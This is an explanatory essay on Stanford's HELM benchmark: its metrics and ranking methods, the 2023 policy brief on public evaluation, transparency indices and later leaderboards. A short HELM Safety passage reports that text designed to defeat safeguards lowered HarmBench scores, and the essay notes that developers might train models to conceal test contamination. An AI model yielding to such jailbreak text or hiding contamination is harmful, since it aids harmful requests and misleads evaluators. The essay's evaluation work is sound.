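# Stanford's HELM and public evaluation as a basis for holding AI developers accountable

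## What is HELM, and why did its authors take it to policymakers?

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, or HELM, is a project of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). From November 2022, its researchers gave many language models the same tests, scored the answers on several criteria besides accuracy, and published every prompt and answer. In February 2023, they offered it to policymakers as a way for outsiders to understand AI models. The project has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, so volunteers keep the software and results available but add nothing new to the leaderboards.

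A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. It is one kind of foundation model, which is a model trained on broad data that people can put to many uses, such as summarising a news story, answering an exam question or flagging an abusive comment. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Who can run one depends on who has access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model (the learned numbers that make it up) and run it independently. The developer of a limited-access model keeps the weights, and outsiders pay to use the model through an interface. The public cannot use a closed model at all.

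In 2022 each developer chose its own tests. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, reviewed the published evaluations of more than 40 models and counted 405 datasets, which developers had used very unevenly. HELM has 16 core scenarios, each a use to test, specified by a task, a domain and a language. On average a model had results on 17.9% of them, even after the team gathered results scattered across other people's papers. The original papers for Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model had no datasets in common, so readers could not compare the two models directly from those papers. The team found no public results for several models, including some from AI21 Labs, Cohere and Yandex. Even results on the same dataset were not always comparable. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, some researchers had reported T5's accuracy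 after further training, while the figures for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from prompting alone.

The team then ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the core scenarios and raised coverage to 96.0%; technical problems with particular models account for the rest. Ten of the models were open, 17 limited-access and three closed. The increase from 17.9% to 96.0% somewhat overstates the improvement, because coverage is measured against HELM's own list of scenarios, and several of those had never been used to test any of these models. The case of T5 and Anthropic's model does not depend on that list and is probably the better evidence that earlier testing was inadequate.

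In HELM, "holistic" means, in part, broad coverage with an open statement of the gaps. Earlier benchmarks were collections of datasets, and readers could not easily tell what their makers had left out. The HELM team first mapped the possible scenarios and metrics, then selected some based on social relevance, coverage and cost, and listed what was missing. In 2022 the omissions included every language but English, uses such as copywriting, and any measure of how people and models work together.

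Holistic evaluation also means applying several metrics to the same scenario. A metric is a rule that turns a model's answers into a number, and HELM has seven kinds, including accuracy and fairness. Researchers had usually measured accuracy on one dataset and qualities such as toxic language on separate datasets made for the purpose, which hid any trade-off between them. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of core scenario and metric.

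The remaining principle is to test every model under standard conditions, with the same scenarios and the same method of prompting, so that differences in scores reflect the models and not the skill of the testers. The team concede that this is not fully neutral, because a model that does badly with HELM's prompts may do well with others.

The three principles rest on a claim by Liang and colleagues that benchmarks "encode values and priorities". Developers work to raise the scores that others will look at, so whoever picks the tests has some say in what developers build. The weight each metric deserves also depends on the use. A company that wants to run a model on a phone will care more about efficiency than a law firm will. The team therefore doubted that any single formula for combining the scores could suit everyone's values. They also observed that influential benchmarks tend to come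 from rich and powerful institutions, including their own, Stanford. HELM's English-only testing likewise sets a priority, whatever the reason for it.

### The argument of the policy brief

On 28 February 2023 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the parent of CRFM, published a brief by Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Zhang, Tony Lee and Percy Liang. By then HELM covered 34 models. Bommasani had already sketched the motive in the slides of a talk, where Bommasani complained that public discussion of AI was often untethered from actual results and urged policymakers to ground their decisions in concrete evaluations. Stanford HAI's *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* (2023) gives an example of what is at stake: a moderation tool that cannot tell an offensive use of a word from a satirical one could censor people from marginalised communities. Set out in steps, the case for public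 evaluation is this:

1. The most accurate language models are not open.
2. Companies are likeliest to deploy the most accurate models, so the models that affect the most people are also those that outsiders can inspect least.
3. Outsiders cannot regulate what they do not understand.
4. Public evaluation gives them that understanding.
5. Policy should therefore promote public evaluation of all language models, and above all of those that are closed or widely deployed.

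HELM's first results supported the claim about accuracy. The strongest performers were a limited-access model from OpenAI and two closed models, one from Anthropic and one from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Liang and colleagues called this a snapshot that could change. It has changed, but the claim still holds. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Outsiders worried about a closed model can therefore soon study an open one that is about as capable, though they cannot assume that the two behave alike.

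The link between accuracy and deployment is looser. Several models in HELM were already on sale or inside products such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, which fits the argument. But Liang and colleagues pointed out that GPT-J, a small open model with mediocre scores, might suit many purposes because it is cheap to run and easy to adapt. Buyers consider price as well as accuracy. The recommendation can still hold, because it lists widely deployed models separately from closed ones.

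The premise that regulation requires understanding holds for some rules but not others. A government that wants to cap a moderation tool's error rate has to measure it, but it can require developers to publish a summary of their training data without looking at test scores. The brief depends only on the more modest claim that rules about a model's behaviour require evidence about that behaviour, which seems hard to deny.

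The brief gives priority to closed models, but these are the models over which a voluntary evaluator has the least power, because an outsider needs the developer's consent to test them. Anthropic and Microsoft gave theirs, but HELM's first edition lacked Google's PaLM and LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla because the team had no access to them. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that CRFM drew on its relationships with developers to get the access it had. They also asked how the public could benchmark models that companies use without telling anyone they exist.

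Bommasani and his co-authors did not settle who must grant access or who should pay. The first round of HELM took 4,939 runs, each a test of one model on one scenario. It cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor time for the open ones. These are small amounts for a government. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, their post announcing the project, Bommasani, Liang and Lee reported that AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI supplied credits for testing their own models, and that Google, whose models were also in the benchmark, helped to fund the work. Public evaluation of this kind therefore depended on the goodwill of the companies being evaluated, though nothing here shows that their support influenced the results.

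The brief also does not specify what score is acceptable or what should follow from a bad one. HELM alone could not have settled what is acceptable. It produces a large table of scores, and a reader has to decide which scenarios and metrics matter more before calling one model better than another. Calling a model good enough for a particular job also requires judging how much error the people affected should have to bear. A developer with a poor score might be embarrassed by its publication but would have no duty to explain or fix anything.

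### Evaluation and disclosure

A further problem is that "transparency" can mean either evaluation or disclosure. Stanford HAI introduces the brief by complaining that the public cannot see into these models, from their code to the data used to train and test them. It then offers evaluation as the way forward. But evaluating a model means running it and recording what it does, which does not supply the missing code or data. Disclosure is different because the developer reveals facts that only it holds, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power the training took, and who uses the model.

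By design, HELM treats a model as a black box that takes in a prompt and returns text, along with the probabilities the model assigned to that text. Liang and colleagues assume no access to the training data or the model's internal workings, because a researcher using an ordinary paid interface has none. This limits what their findings can explain. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first for accuracy, but their table of models lists its size as unknown. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, a form of further training with human feedback, was highly effective, but they could not describe how the companies had done it because that information was not public.

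The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate project by a team that includes Bommasani and Liang, has measured disclosure since 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 items of information it publishes about its main model. The items cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. Two team members judged each item independently, and the companies could then contest the result. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

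Part of that fall comes from changes in how transparency was measured. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The set of companies also changed, as did the reporting. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, says that 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to write their own reports, down from 74% the year before. A company writing its own report can reveal things that no outsider would find. Still, scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both years, and some of the losses were unrelated to the new items. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 neither disclosed this information. A real decline therefore seems likely, though 17 or 18 points is not a good measure of it.

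The index is useful for judging the brief because test results were plentiful in the same year. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, though only two released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. By contrast, companies earned an average of 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data and 26% on computing power. The team attributes this to commercial incentives, since good scores help to sell a model, while facts about training data may help a plaintiff in a copyright suit. If they are right, more testing will not lead to more disclosure.

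A better benchmark can't supply the missing information either, because no prompt will reliably reveal what a developer paid for its data, how much electricity the training consumed, or how widely its model is used. Policymakers need usage data to follow the brief's recommendation to give priority to widely deployed models, but none of the 13 companies published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

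Disclosure cannot replace evaluation either. The index gives credit for publishing information regardless of what it shows, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its model is accurate or safe. Facts about how a developer built a model, such as its size, are also a poor guide to how it behaves. In HELM's first results, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model did about as well on most scenarios as a Microsoft and NVIDIA model ten times its size.

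Evaluation depends on disclosure in one respect. If the test items were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will overstate its ability. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a score correctly without knowing the extent of this overlap, also called contamination. They give the example of GPT-4, which solved all of ten programming problems published before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. Outsiders cannot measure the overlap directly without the training data, and the methods for estimating it from a model's answers are unreliable, especially if the developer has trained the model to conceal it.

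Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models in 2024 and found that nine came with either open training data or usable figures on the overlap between training and test data. Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI had published such figures for their models in that study. In the 2025 index, no company, including those three, earned the point on overlap for its newer model. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers who report results on a public test should report the overlap alongside them, much as statisticians report a confidence interval with an estimate.

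## How does HELM turn a model's answers into public scores?

To interpret a score, readers also need to know how the HELM team produced it. Liang and colleagues illustrate the process with a question from the anatomy part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. It asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and homeostasis is correct. (Anatomy is only the illustration. To save money, the team scored models on five of the 57 subjects, and anatomy was not among them.)

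### From question to score

The anatomy exam is a scenario, which in practice is a list of items. Each item has an input, here the question, and a list of possible answers with the correct one labeled. The team uses some items as worked examples and the rest as the test.

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the team has to turn each item into a prompt, a step they call adaptation. The anatomy prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Five solved questions follow, each with its lettered options and the correct letter. The test question comes last, with its options and the word "Answer:", and the model has to supply the letter. The solved questions show the model what to do without further training.

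The team also fixes the settings, which for this question require the model to return only its most probable next token (a word or a piece of one). If it returns D, the letter for homeostasis, it scores 1, and any other letter scores 0. The average across all items is the model's accuracy on the exam. The team used up to 1,000 test items per scenario and ran each test three times with different solved examples, because the choice of examples can change the score.

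HELM gives every model the same prompts, whereas developers can choose prompts that suit their own models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of Google's Gemini Ultra, which scored 90.04% on MMLU with a method in which the model reasons before answering, and 83.7% with the usual five examples in the prompt. Google compared the higher figure with a five-example score for OpenAI's GPT-4.

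### The seven metrics

Treating the model as a black box limited what the team could measure. Liang and colleagues listed the qualities that AI conferences treat as research topics, then kept those that an outsider could assess without knowing how a model works inside or where people use it. This left seven kinds of metric. They excluded interpretability because it requires access to the model's internals, and accountability and transparency because they depend on the wider system and the society around the model.

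HELM measures accuracy with a standard metric suited to each task. For multiple choice, this is the share of questions the model answers correctly. For short written answers, it is the word overlap with a reference answer, and summaries get a similar measure. Word overlap is only a rough guide to quality, and the team judged the summaries to be much better than their scores suggested. Accuracy is also an average over items, so a model can score high overall and still give poor results for a small group of people.

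Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 sentences a 70% probability of being toxic, about 700 of them should be toxic. To measure the mismatch, the team sorts a model's answers by the probability it gave them and divides them into ten bins of equal size. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

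ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and confidence_b is the average probability in the bin. Suppose there are two bins with five answers each. In one bin the model is 60% confident on average and gets 40% right, and in the other it is 90% confident and gets 80% right. The error is half of 0.20 plus half of 0.10, or 0.15.

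A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence will be almost perfectly calibrated. HELM Classic also reports accuracy on the tenth of items where the model is most confident. This can help a company decide whether to let the model handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a person.

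Robustness is accuracy under small changes to the input, such as misspellings or unusual capital letters, that leave the correct answer the same. The software makes altered versions of each item and keeps the model's lowest score among them:

Worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i min_{v in V_i} score(v)

V_i is the set of altered versions of item i, and N is the number of items. A model that answers two versions of a question correctly and a third wrongly scores zero on that question. Adding more altered versions therefore cannot raise the score.

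For two scenarios, the team also had items that people had rewritten to change the correct answer, and these were harder. GLM, a model from Tsinghua University, lost only 1.7 percentage points on film reviews under the automatic changes, but its score fell from 95.6% to 86.9% on the rewritten reviews. The automatic changes therefore probably understate how fragile models are.

HELM scores fairness with the same worst-case formula but alters the text differently. It rewrites Standard American English as African American English, or replaces words associated with a race or gender. Where a dataset records who wrote a text or whom it mentions, HELM also reports accuracy for each group.

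HELM measures bias in the text a model writes, whether or not the answer is correct. It counts the words associated with different groups and compares each group's share with an even split. If a model's answers contain five male terms and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7. Each is 0.214 away from one half, so the bias score is 0.214. The same calculation for words that appear near "mathematician" gives a stereotyping score. An even split is not always the right standard, since an accurate summary of a story about a men's football match will mention more men.

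HELM measures toxicity as the share of a model's answers flagged by Perspective API, an automated detector of abusive language. Liang and colleagues chose this detector because other researchers had already studied its faults in detail. In their own illustration, it flags a phrase about the son of an immigrant grocer, which may be a mistake.

Efficiency covers the energy used and carbon emitted in training, where developers have published enough to estimate them, and the time a model takes to answer. A commercial model's response time depends partly on its owner's hardware and on how many other people are using it. The team therefore estimated response time without delays from other users and, for models whose design is public, also estimated it on standard hardware.

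HELM cannot score the anatomy exam on all seven metrics, because a model that answers with one letter writes nothing to check for bias or toxicity. HELM Classic leaves out 14 pairings of core scenario and metric, and eight of them come from four multiple-choice scenarios with this problem. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness for two summarisation scenarios. The team doubted that altering the input would give valid results for such long answers. For the anatomy exam, the record might show 0.571 for accuracy, 0.551 for robustness, 0.524 for fairness and 0.221 for calibration error.

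Besides the 16 core scenarios, HELM Classic has 26 targeted ones that test particular abilities and risks, including reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text. These have their own measures; to test copying, for example, the team gave a model the opening of a passage from a book and measured how much of the original it reproduced.

### How HELM ranks models

To rank the models on a metric, HELM Classic uses the mean win rate. This is the share of other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over the scenarios:

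Mean win rate of model m = (1/S) Σ_s (number of models that m beats on scenario s) / (M − 1)

S is the number of scenarios and M is the number of models. A model that beats every other model on every scenario scores 1. A model that scores 0.5 has an even chance of beating a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen scenario.

In *HELM Lite*, which introduced a smaller benchmark, Liang, Mai and colleagues explained why they count wins instead of averaging scores. They doubted that an average of multiple-choice accuracy and word overlap means much, because the two are different quantities. Counting wins avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the models within each scenario, though they acknowledged that a win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

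This can change which model comes first. Take four imaginary models and three tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Plain average | Mean win rate, all four models | Mean win rate, A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.44 | – |
| D | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.11 | – |

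With all four models present, A beats all three rivals on test 1 and two of the three on each of the other tests, so its mean win rate is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.78. B beats none of its rivals on test 1 and all of them on tests 2 and 3, so its mean win rate is 0.67. If C and D are removed, B beats A on two of the three tests and leads by 0.67 to 0.33, even though both models' answers are the same as before.

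A had led because C and D score between A and B on test 1, which gives A two extra wins there and B none. On the other tests, C and D lose to both A and B, so they add the same number of wins to each. The plain averages of A and B stay at 0.77 and 0.73 whichever other models are on the list.

The same thing happened in HELM itself. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that the top two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, swapped places depending on whether a weaker Cohere model was in the comparison. They expect this to be common, because companies often release one model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest but do slightly worse on every scenario, so the largest beats each of them every time, which raises its win rate. A developer could deliberately raise a model's rank by submitting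 many slightly worse copies of it, though Perlitz and colleagues did not expect anyone to try. A win rate would therefore be a poor basis for a fixed legal requirement, since a model could fail it merely because the list of competitors had changed.

Later HELM leaderboards report a mean score instead. For example, in *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), which tests how well models handle very long inputs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came first with an average of 0.588 over five tasks. Adding another model to the leaderboard would not change that figure.

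Averaging brings back a problem that win rates avoid, because tasks on which models' scores differ little have little effect on the ranking. On one of the five tasks, summarising a novel, all the scores lie between 0.110 and 0.176, while on a question-answering task they run from 0.35 to 0.70. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored highest on the summaries but came eighth of the 11 models listed. Ranked by mean win rate on the same results, it would tie with the models now in sixth and seventh place.

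### What the 2022 run found

The first round of HELM used 17.4 million queries, and the cost varied widely between models. Testing OpenAI's small ada model cost $169, while testing AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo cost $10,926.

These models are long out of date, but their results are still useful for judging the method. By HELM's measures, accurate models were usually robust and fair too, so the team dropped the robustness and fairness metrics from HELM Lite in 2023. Accuracy was a reasonable guide to how models ranked overall on both, but it missed some large failures on particular scenarios.

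TNLG, the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts. It scored 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the HELM team altered the inputs. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have had no warning that ordinary typing errors might cause trouble. The lower figure counts only the worst result for each question, so it does not show that a typical misspelling would nearly halve the model's score.

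The team also measured how well models predicted the text of tweets, using bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction. Meta's OPT did best of all the models, but it needed about 40% more bits per byte for African American English (2.114) than for White English (1.506). The dataset's makers had inferred the demographic labels from users' locations, so the categories are approximate. Still, the gap is large, and the team generally found similar disparities in every model when they had data on groups.

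BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous cases, the text does not give enough information to answer, so the correct response is that the answer is unknown. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model on BBQ, at 89.5%, followed by T0++ at 48.4% and TNLG at 44.9%. These were the only three models whose bias in the ambiguous cases matched common social stereotypes. The other models' bias went against those stereotypes. Three models are too few to establish that accuracy and stereotyping go together, and the pattern was less clear when the text did supply the answer. Still, anyone who chose a model by its accuracy on BBQ would have picked one with the bias that the test was meant to detect.

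HELM also tested models on a task close to that of the moderation tool in the policy brief, deciding whether online comments were toxic. Most did little better than chance. When the team altered the inputs, OPT's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mentioned White people. OPT was too inaccurate to use as a moderator in this form, but the unequal drop is the sort of harm the brief had warned about.

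### What outsiders can check

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documents HELM's software, which includes a web page for reading the published prompts and answers one by one. An outsider who doubts a score can therefore look up the questions, read the model's answers, and grade them again.

The published answers are useful because a correct answer can still lose marks. In HELM Lite, models sometimes gave the right answer in the wrong format, usually by adding too much conversational text, and the software marked them down. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it was worse at following the instructions. The team defended the strict marking, arguing that a program reading the answers would need the right format. Someone who wants a model to talk to people might disagree, and could use the published answers to count how many errors were only in the format.

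Outsiders can also score the same answers differently. A researcher who distrusts Perspective API can run another toxicity detector on them, and a reader who dislikes win rates can calculate average scores instead. Neither needs the developer's permission or has to pay to use the model again.

HELM's software is open source, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on an open model. Repeating it on a limited-access model is harder because the company can change or withdraw the model. Liang and colleagues recorded when they sent their queries because the results apply only to the version available at the time. Readers also cannot tell from the published answers whether the questions were in the training data, or how a model would have answered a prompt the team never sent.

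A June 2026 correction to HELM's Arabic leaderboard shows the sort of mistake that published prompts can expose. *HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, describes the leaderboard, which combines seven sets of tests. In two of them, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA, some questions refer to a passage of text. A bug left the passages out of the prompts, so the models had to answer without them. The scores alone would not have revealed this, because a low mark looks the same whether the passage is missing or the question is difficult. Someone reading the prompts could have noticed that the passage was missing.

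The team fixed the bug, issued a second version of the board and published a notice on 3 June, two days after HELM entered maintenance mode. The correction changed some scores slightly. Readers had particular reason to want to be able to check this board, because the company Arabic.AI helped produce it and also made the model that came first in the original version. Mai and colleagues linked to the relevant changes in the public code but did not report who found the bug, so it may have been the team rather than an outsider.

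## Who used HELM, and what became of it?

In December 2023, Liang and colleagues released HELM Lite to replace the original HELM, which they called "quite heavyweight." HELM Lite had nine scenarios and tested only what models can do, leaving safety for a separate project. The team began calling the original version HELM Classic.

### What HELM Lite left out

HELM Lite ran each test once, whereas HELM Classic had run it three times with different worked examples. The team accepted that individual results would vary more and hoped the totals would stay stable. They dropped a search task because it was expensive to run, and added medical licensing questions, legal reasoning and translation into English from five other languages.

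The HELM team dropped calibration because the interfaces of many newer models did not supply the probabilities needed to measure it. Largely for the same reason, the team stopped measuring how well models predict text, which was how it had found the gap between African American English and White English. Leaving the probabilities out of an interface, whatever the motive, was enough to end both kinds of public measurement, even if the company refused no one access.

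The team dropped robustness and fairness because both had correlated with accuracy in 2022. They made this claim only about the simple versions of the two metrics that HELM Classic used.

Recent models make it possible to test that reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the team ran them repeatedly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across both the repeats and the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%.

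Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The spread between the models is more informative. Their accuracy on a single try differed by no more than about two percentage points, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Someone choosing among them by accuracy alone would miss most of that difference.

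This is consistent with the HELM team's claim, which was only that robust models tend to be accurate. That could hold across all 18 models and still be of little help in choosing among the best five. The comparison is also imperfect, because Kelly and colleagues built their families from prompts that had produced an error from at least one of five models in four tries, which favours questions that models answer inconsistently. Visual tasks also produced 73% of the wrong answers, and HELM Lite tests only text. Dropping the altered inputs was probably a sensible way to save resources when ranking models in 2023, when their accuracy still differed widely, but it is harder to justify once the leading models have nearly the same accuracy.

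### The later leaderboards

The team planned to build their safety benchmark with a working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. In April 2024 the working group published its own early version, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024). That version covered one use, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and had tests for seven of 13 hazard categories. In May 2024 Stanford CRFM released an MMLU leaderboard with a score for each of the 57 subjects, while HELM Lite had used five.

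HELM Safety followed in November 2024, combining five benchmarks that other researchers had made. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) wanted it to do for safety what HELM had done for accuracy. *HELM Safety* cites a survey which found that only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate the leading models by March 2024.

Kaiyom and colleagues tested 24 models on HELM Safety's five benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score. The hardest benchmark was HarmBench, which consists of requests for help with harmful acts such as writing a deceptive email. In a test of nine models, adding text designed to defeat a model's safeguards lowered HarmBench scores by an average of 26%. They warned that HELM Safety cannot establish that a model is safe, and that even the best performers were very likely to behave unsafely at times.

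*MedHELM*, from May 2025, applied HELM's method to medicine. Models were scoring about 99% on licensing exams such as MedQA, the medical test in HELM Lite, but passing an exam is a small part of what hospitals might want from a model. To build it, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks, then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover the main areas of the list. The nine models they tested scored 0.74 to 0.85 out of 1 on writing clinical notes, but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work.

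Which model ranked first again depended on the formula. DeepSeek's R1 had the highest win rate, at 66%, while OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score, 0.77 to R1's 0.75.

In its September 2025 post on HELM Long Context, Stanford CRFM (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 led both that leaderboard and the older HELM Capabilities, which measures general ability. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so a buyer could learn little more from Long Context about which model was better.

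HELM added evidence about how well the models handled long inputs. In one task, a long conversation contains several identical requests, such as one for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a specific one. The best score was 0.256. Developers' own results were hard to compare, much as in 2022, because Google had used an internal version of this test that outsiders could not obtain, and Meta had not specified which version of another test it used.

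HELM Arabic, released in December 2025, measures how well models handle Arabic. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, had a mean score of 0.786 in the original version, lower than a closed model from Arabic.AI. The HELM team also extended their software to models that work with images, and Stanford CRFM hosted leaderboards for areas such as finance and regulatory compliance.

HELM covered more subjects as its main benchmark shrank, but its later leaderboards mostly stopped applying several metrics to the same questions, which had been part of the original design. HELM Safety, for instance, measures bias with a dataset made for that purpose, a practice the team had criticised in 2022.

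### Money and access

Like the first edition, HELM Lite relied on the companies it tested. Six of the 11 developers on its leaderboard (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs) gave Liang and colleagues credits to run the companies' models. Together AI gave credits for running the open models.

Bedi and colleagues estimated that one update of the MedHELM leaderboard, with nine models, would cost at most $11,739. About three-fifths of that pays for a panel of three language models to mark the written answers. The sum is modest for a hospital group or a government, but an academic team would have to find the money again for each update.

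Some later partners had a smaller stake in the results. HELM Long Context was a collaboration with the luxury-goods group LVMH, which had no model on the leaderboard. Stanford HAI's Industrial Affiliate Program for companies funded the work. OpenAI had made one of the tests, which used poems about tapirs, but its best model came fourth on it, behind models from Writer, Google and Meta. MedHELM had eight authors from Microsoft, which had no model of its own among the nine tested.

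HELM Arabic had a more direct conflict of interest. Mai and colleagues produced it with Arabic.AI, whose LLM-X model came first overall and on six of the seven sets of tests. The models' answers are published, so anyone who suspects favouritism can compare LLM-X's answers with those of the other models.

The published answers don't show why the partners chose those seven sets of tests, all already available to researchers, or whether Arabic.AI had trained on any of the questions. They also don't cover models that the team left out. Mai and colleagues switched off "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and excluded any model that could not run without it. They disclosed this rule and applied it to every model, but it may have kept some strong competitors off the leaderboard. None of this is evidence that LLM-X's lead was undeserved, but to rule out an unfair advantage,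 an outsider would need to know how the partners made these choices and what data the company had trained on.

Outsiders cannot check all the answers in MedHELM. The team kept 14 of the 35 datasets private, partly to protect patients and partly to keep the questions out of models' training data. Another seven are available only with approval. The reasons for privacy are good, but the restrictions mean readers have to trust the team on much of the benchmark, including on whether a conflict of interest might affect it.

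### Who used the results

Developers used HELM as evidence that they were open to outside testing. In a 2023 statement to the UK government about its safety practices, Anthropic named two outside evaluators of its models, HELM and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had looked for dangerous abilities such as a model's capacity to copy itself. Anthropic cited its participation in HELM but gave no scores in that passage. It also noted that reliable evaluations are hard to build, and called for more funding for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology so that the government could take a larger part in testing.

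Researchers made more use of the individual answers. Stanford AIMS, a research group at the university, has a *SimpleSafetyTests* page that draws on HELM Safety's answers from 81 models to 100 blunt requests for help with things such as violence and self-harm. The group marks the test as saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them.

In June 2025 Sang Truong described a larger project on the Stanford CRFM website. The team took answers from 183 models to more than 78,000 questions on five HELM leaderboards and fitted a Rasch model, a method from educational testing. It gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses the difference to predict whether the answer will be right:

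Probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. Testers learn little about a model's ability from a question it is almost certain to get right or wrong, so they can save money by choosing questions close to the model's level. Truong's team tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose answers they had not used to set the difficulties. Over the first 200 questions, their method estimated its ability more accurately than picking questions at random.

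They could not have done this with average scores, because estimating a question's difficulty requires knowing which models got it right. This is perhaps the best evidence that publishing the raw answers was worthwhile. The team also added the method to HELM's software, so anyone running the tests can use it to cut the cost.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, used HELM to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and its companion sheet, *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), set out scores for eight developers. The second sheet uses AIR-Bench, a HELM leaderboard based on the risks named in regulations and in companies' own policies. The table gives the scores for one model from each company, where 1 is the best possible:

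| Developer | HELM Safety average | HarmBench only | AIR-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Meta | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.79 |
| Z.ai | – | – | 0.55 |

xAI averaged 0.84 on HELM Safety's five tests, not far below OpenAI's 0.98, even though it scored only 0.40 on one of them, HarmBench. The averages are close because all six companies scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests. HarmBench scores are therefore a better guide than the averages to which models will help with harmful requests, and AIR-Bench separates the companies in much the same way.

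The table has gaps because HELM Safety had no scores for the Alibaba and Z.ai models that the Institute wanted to compare. On AIR-Bench, the Institute had to use other models from the same companies. An organisation that relies on someone else's leaderboard can judge only the models that the leaderboard's owners have tested.

The Institute used HELM's scores, whereas Anthropic only cited the project when addressing a government. No law required a developer to submit its model for testing or act on a poor result in either case.

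The US government has since taken a different approach to testing. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. HELM's researchers had no such arrangement and depended on whatever access each company chose to give, but they published their questions and the models' answers. In early November, according to the news site The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge how well the government tests a model.

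### Maintenance mode

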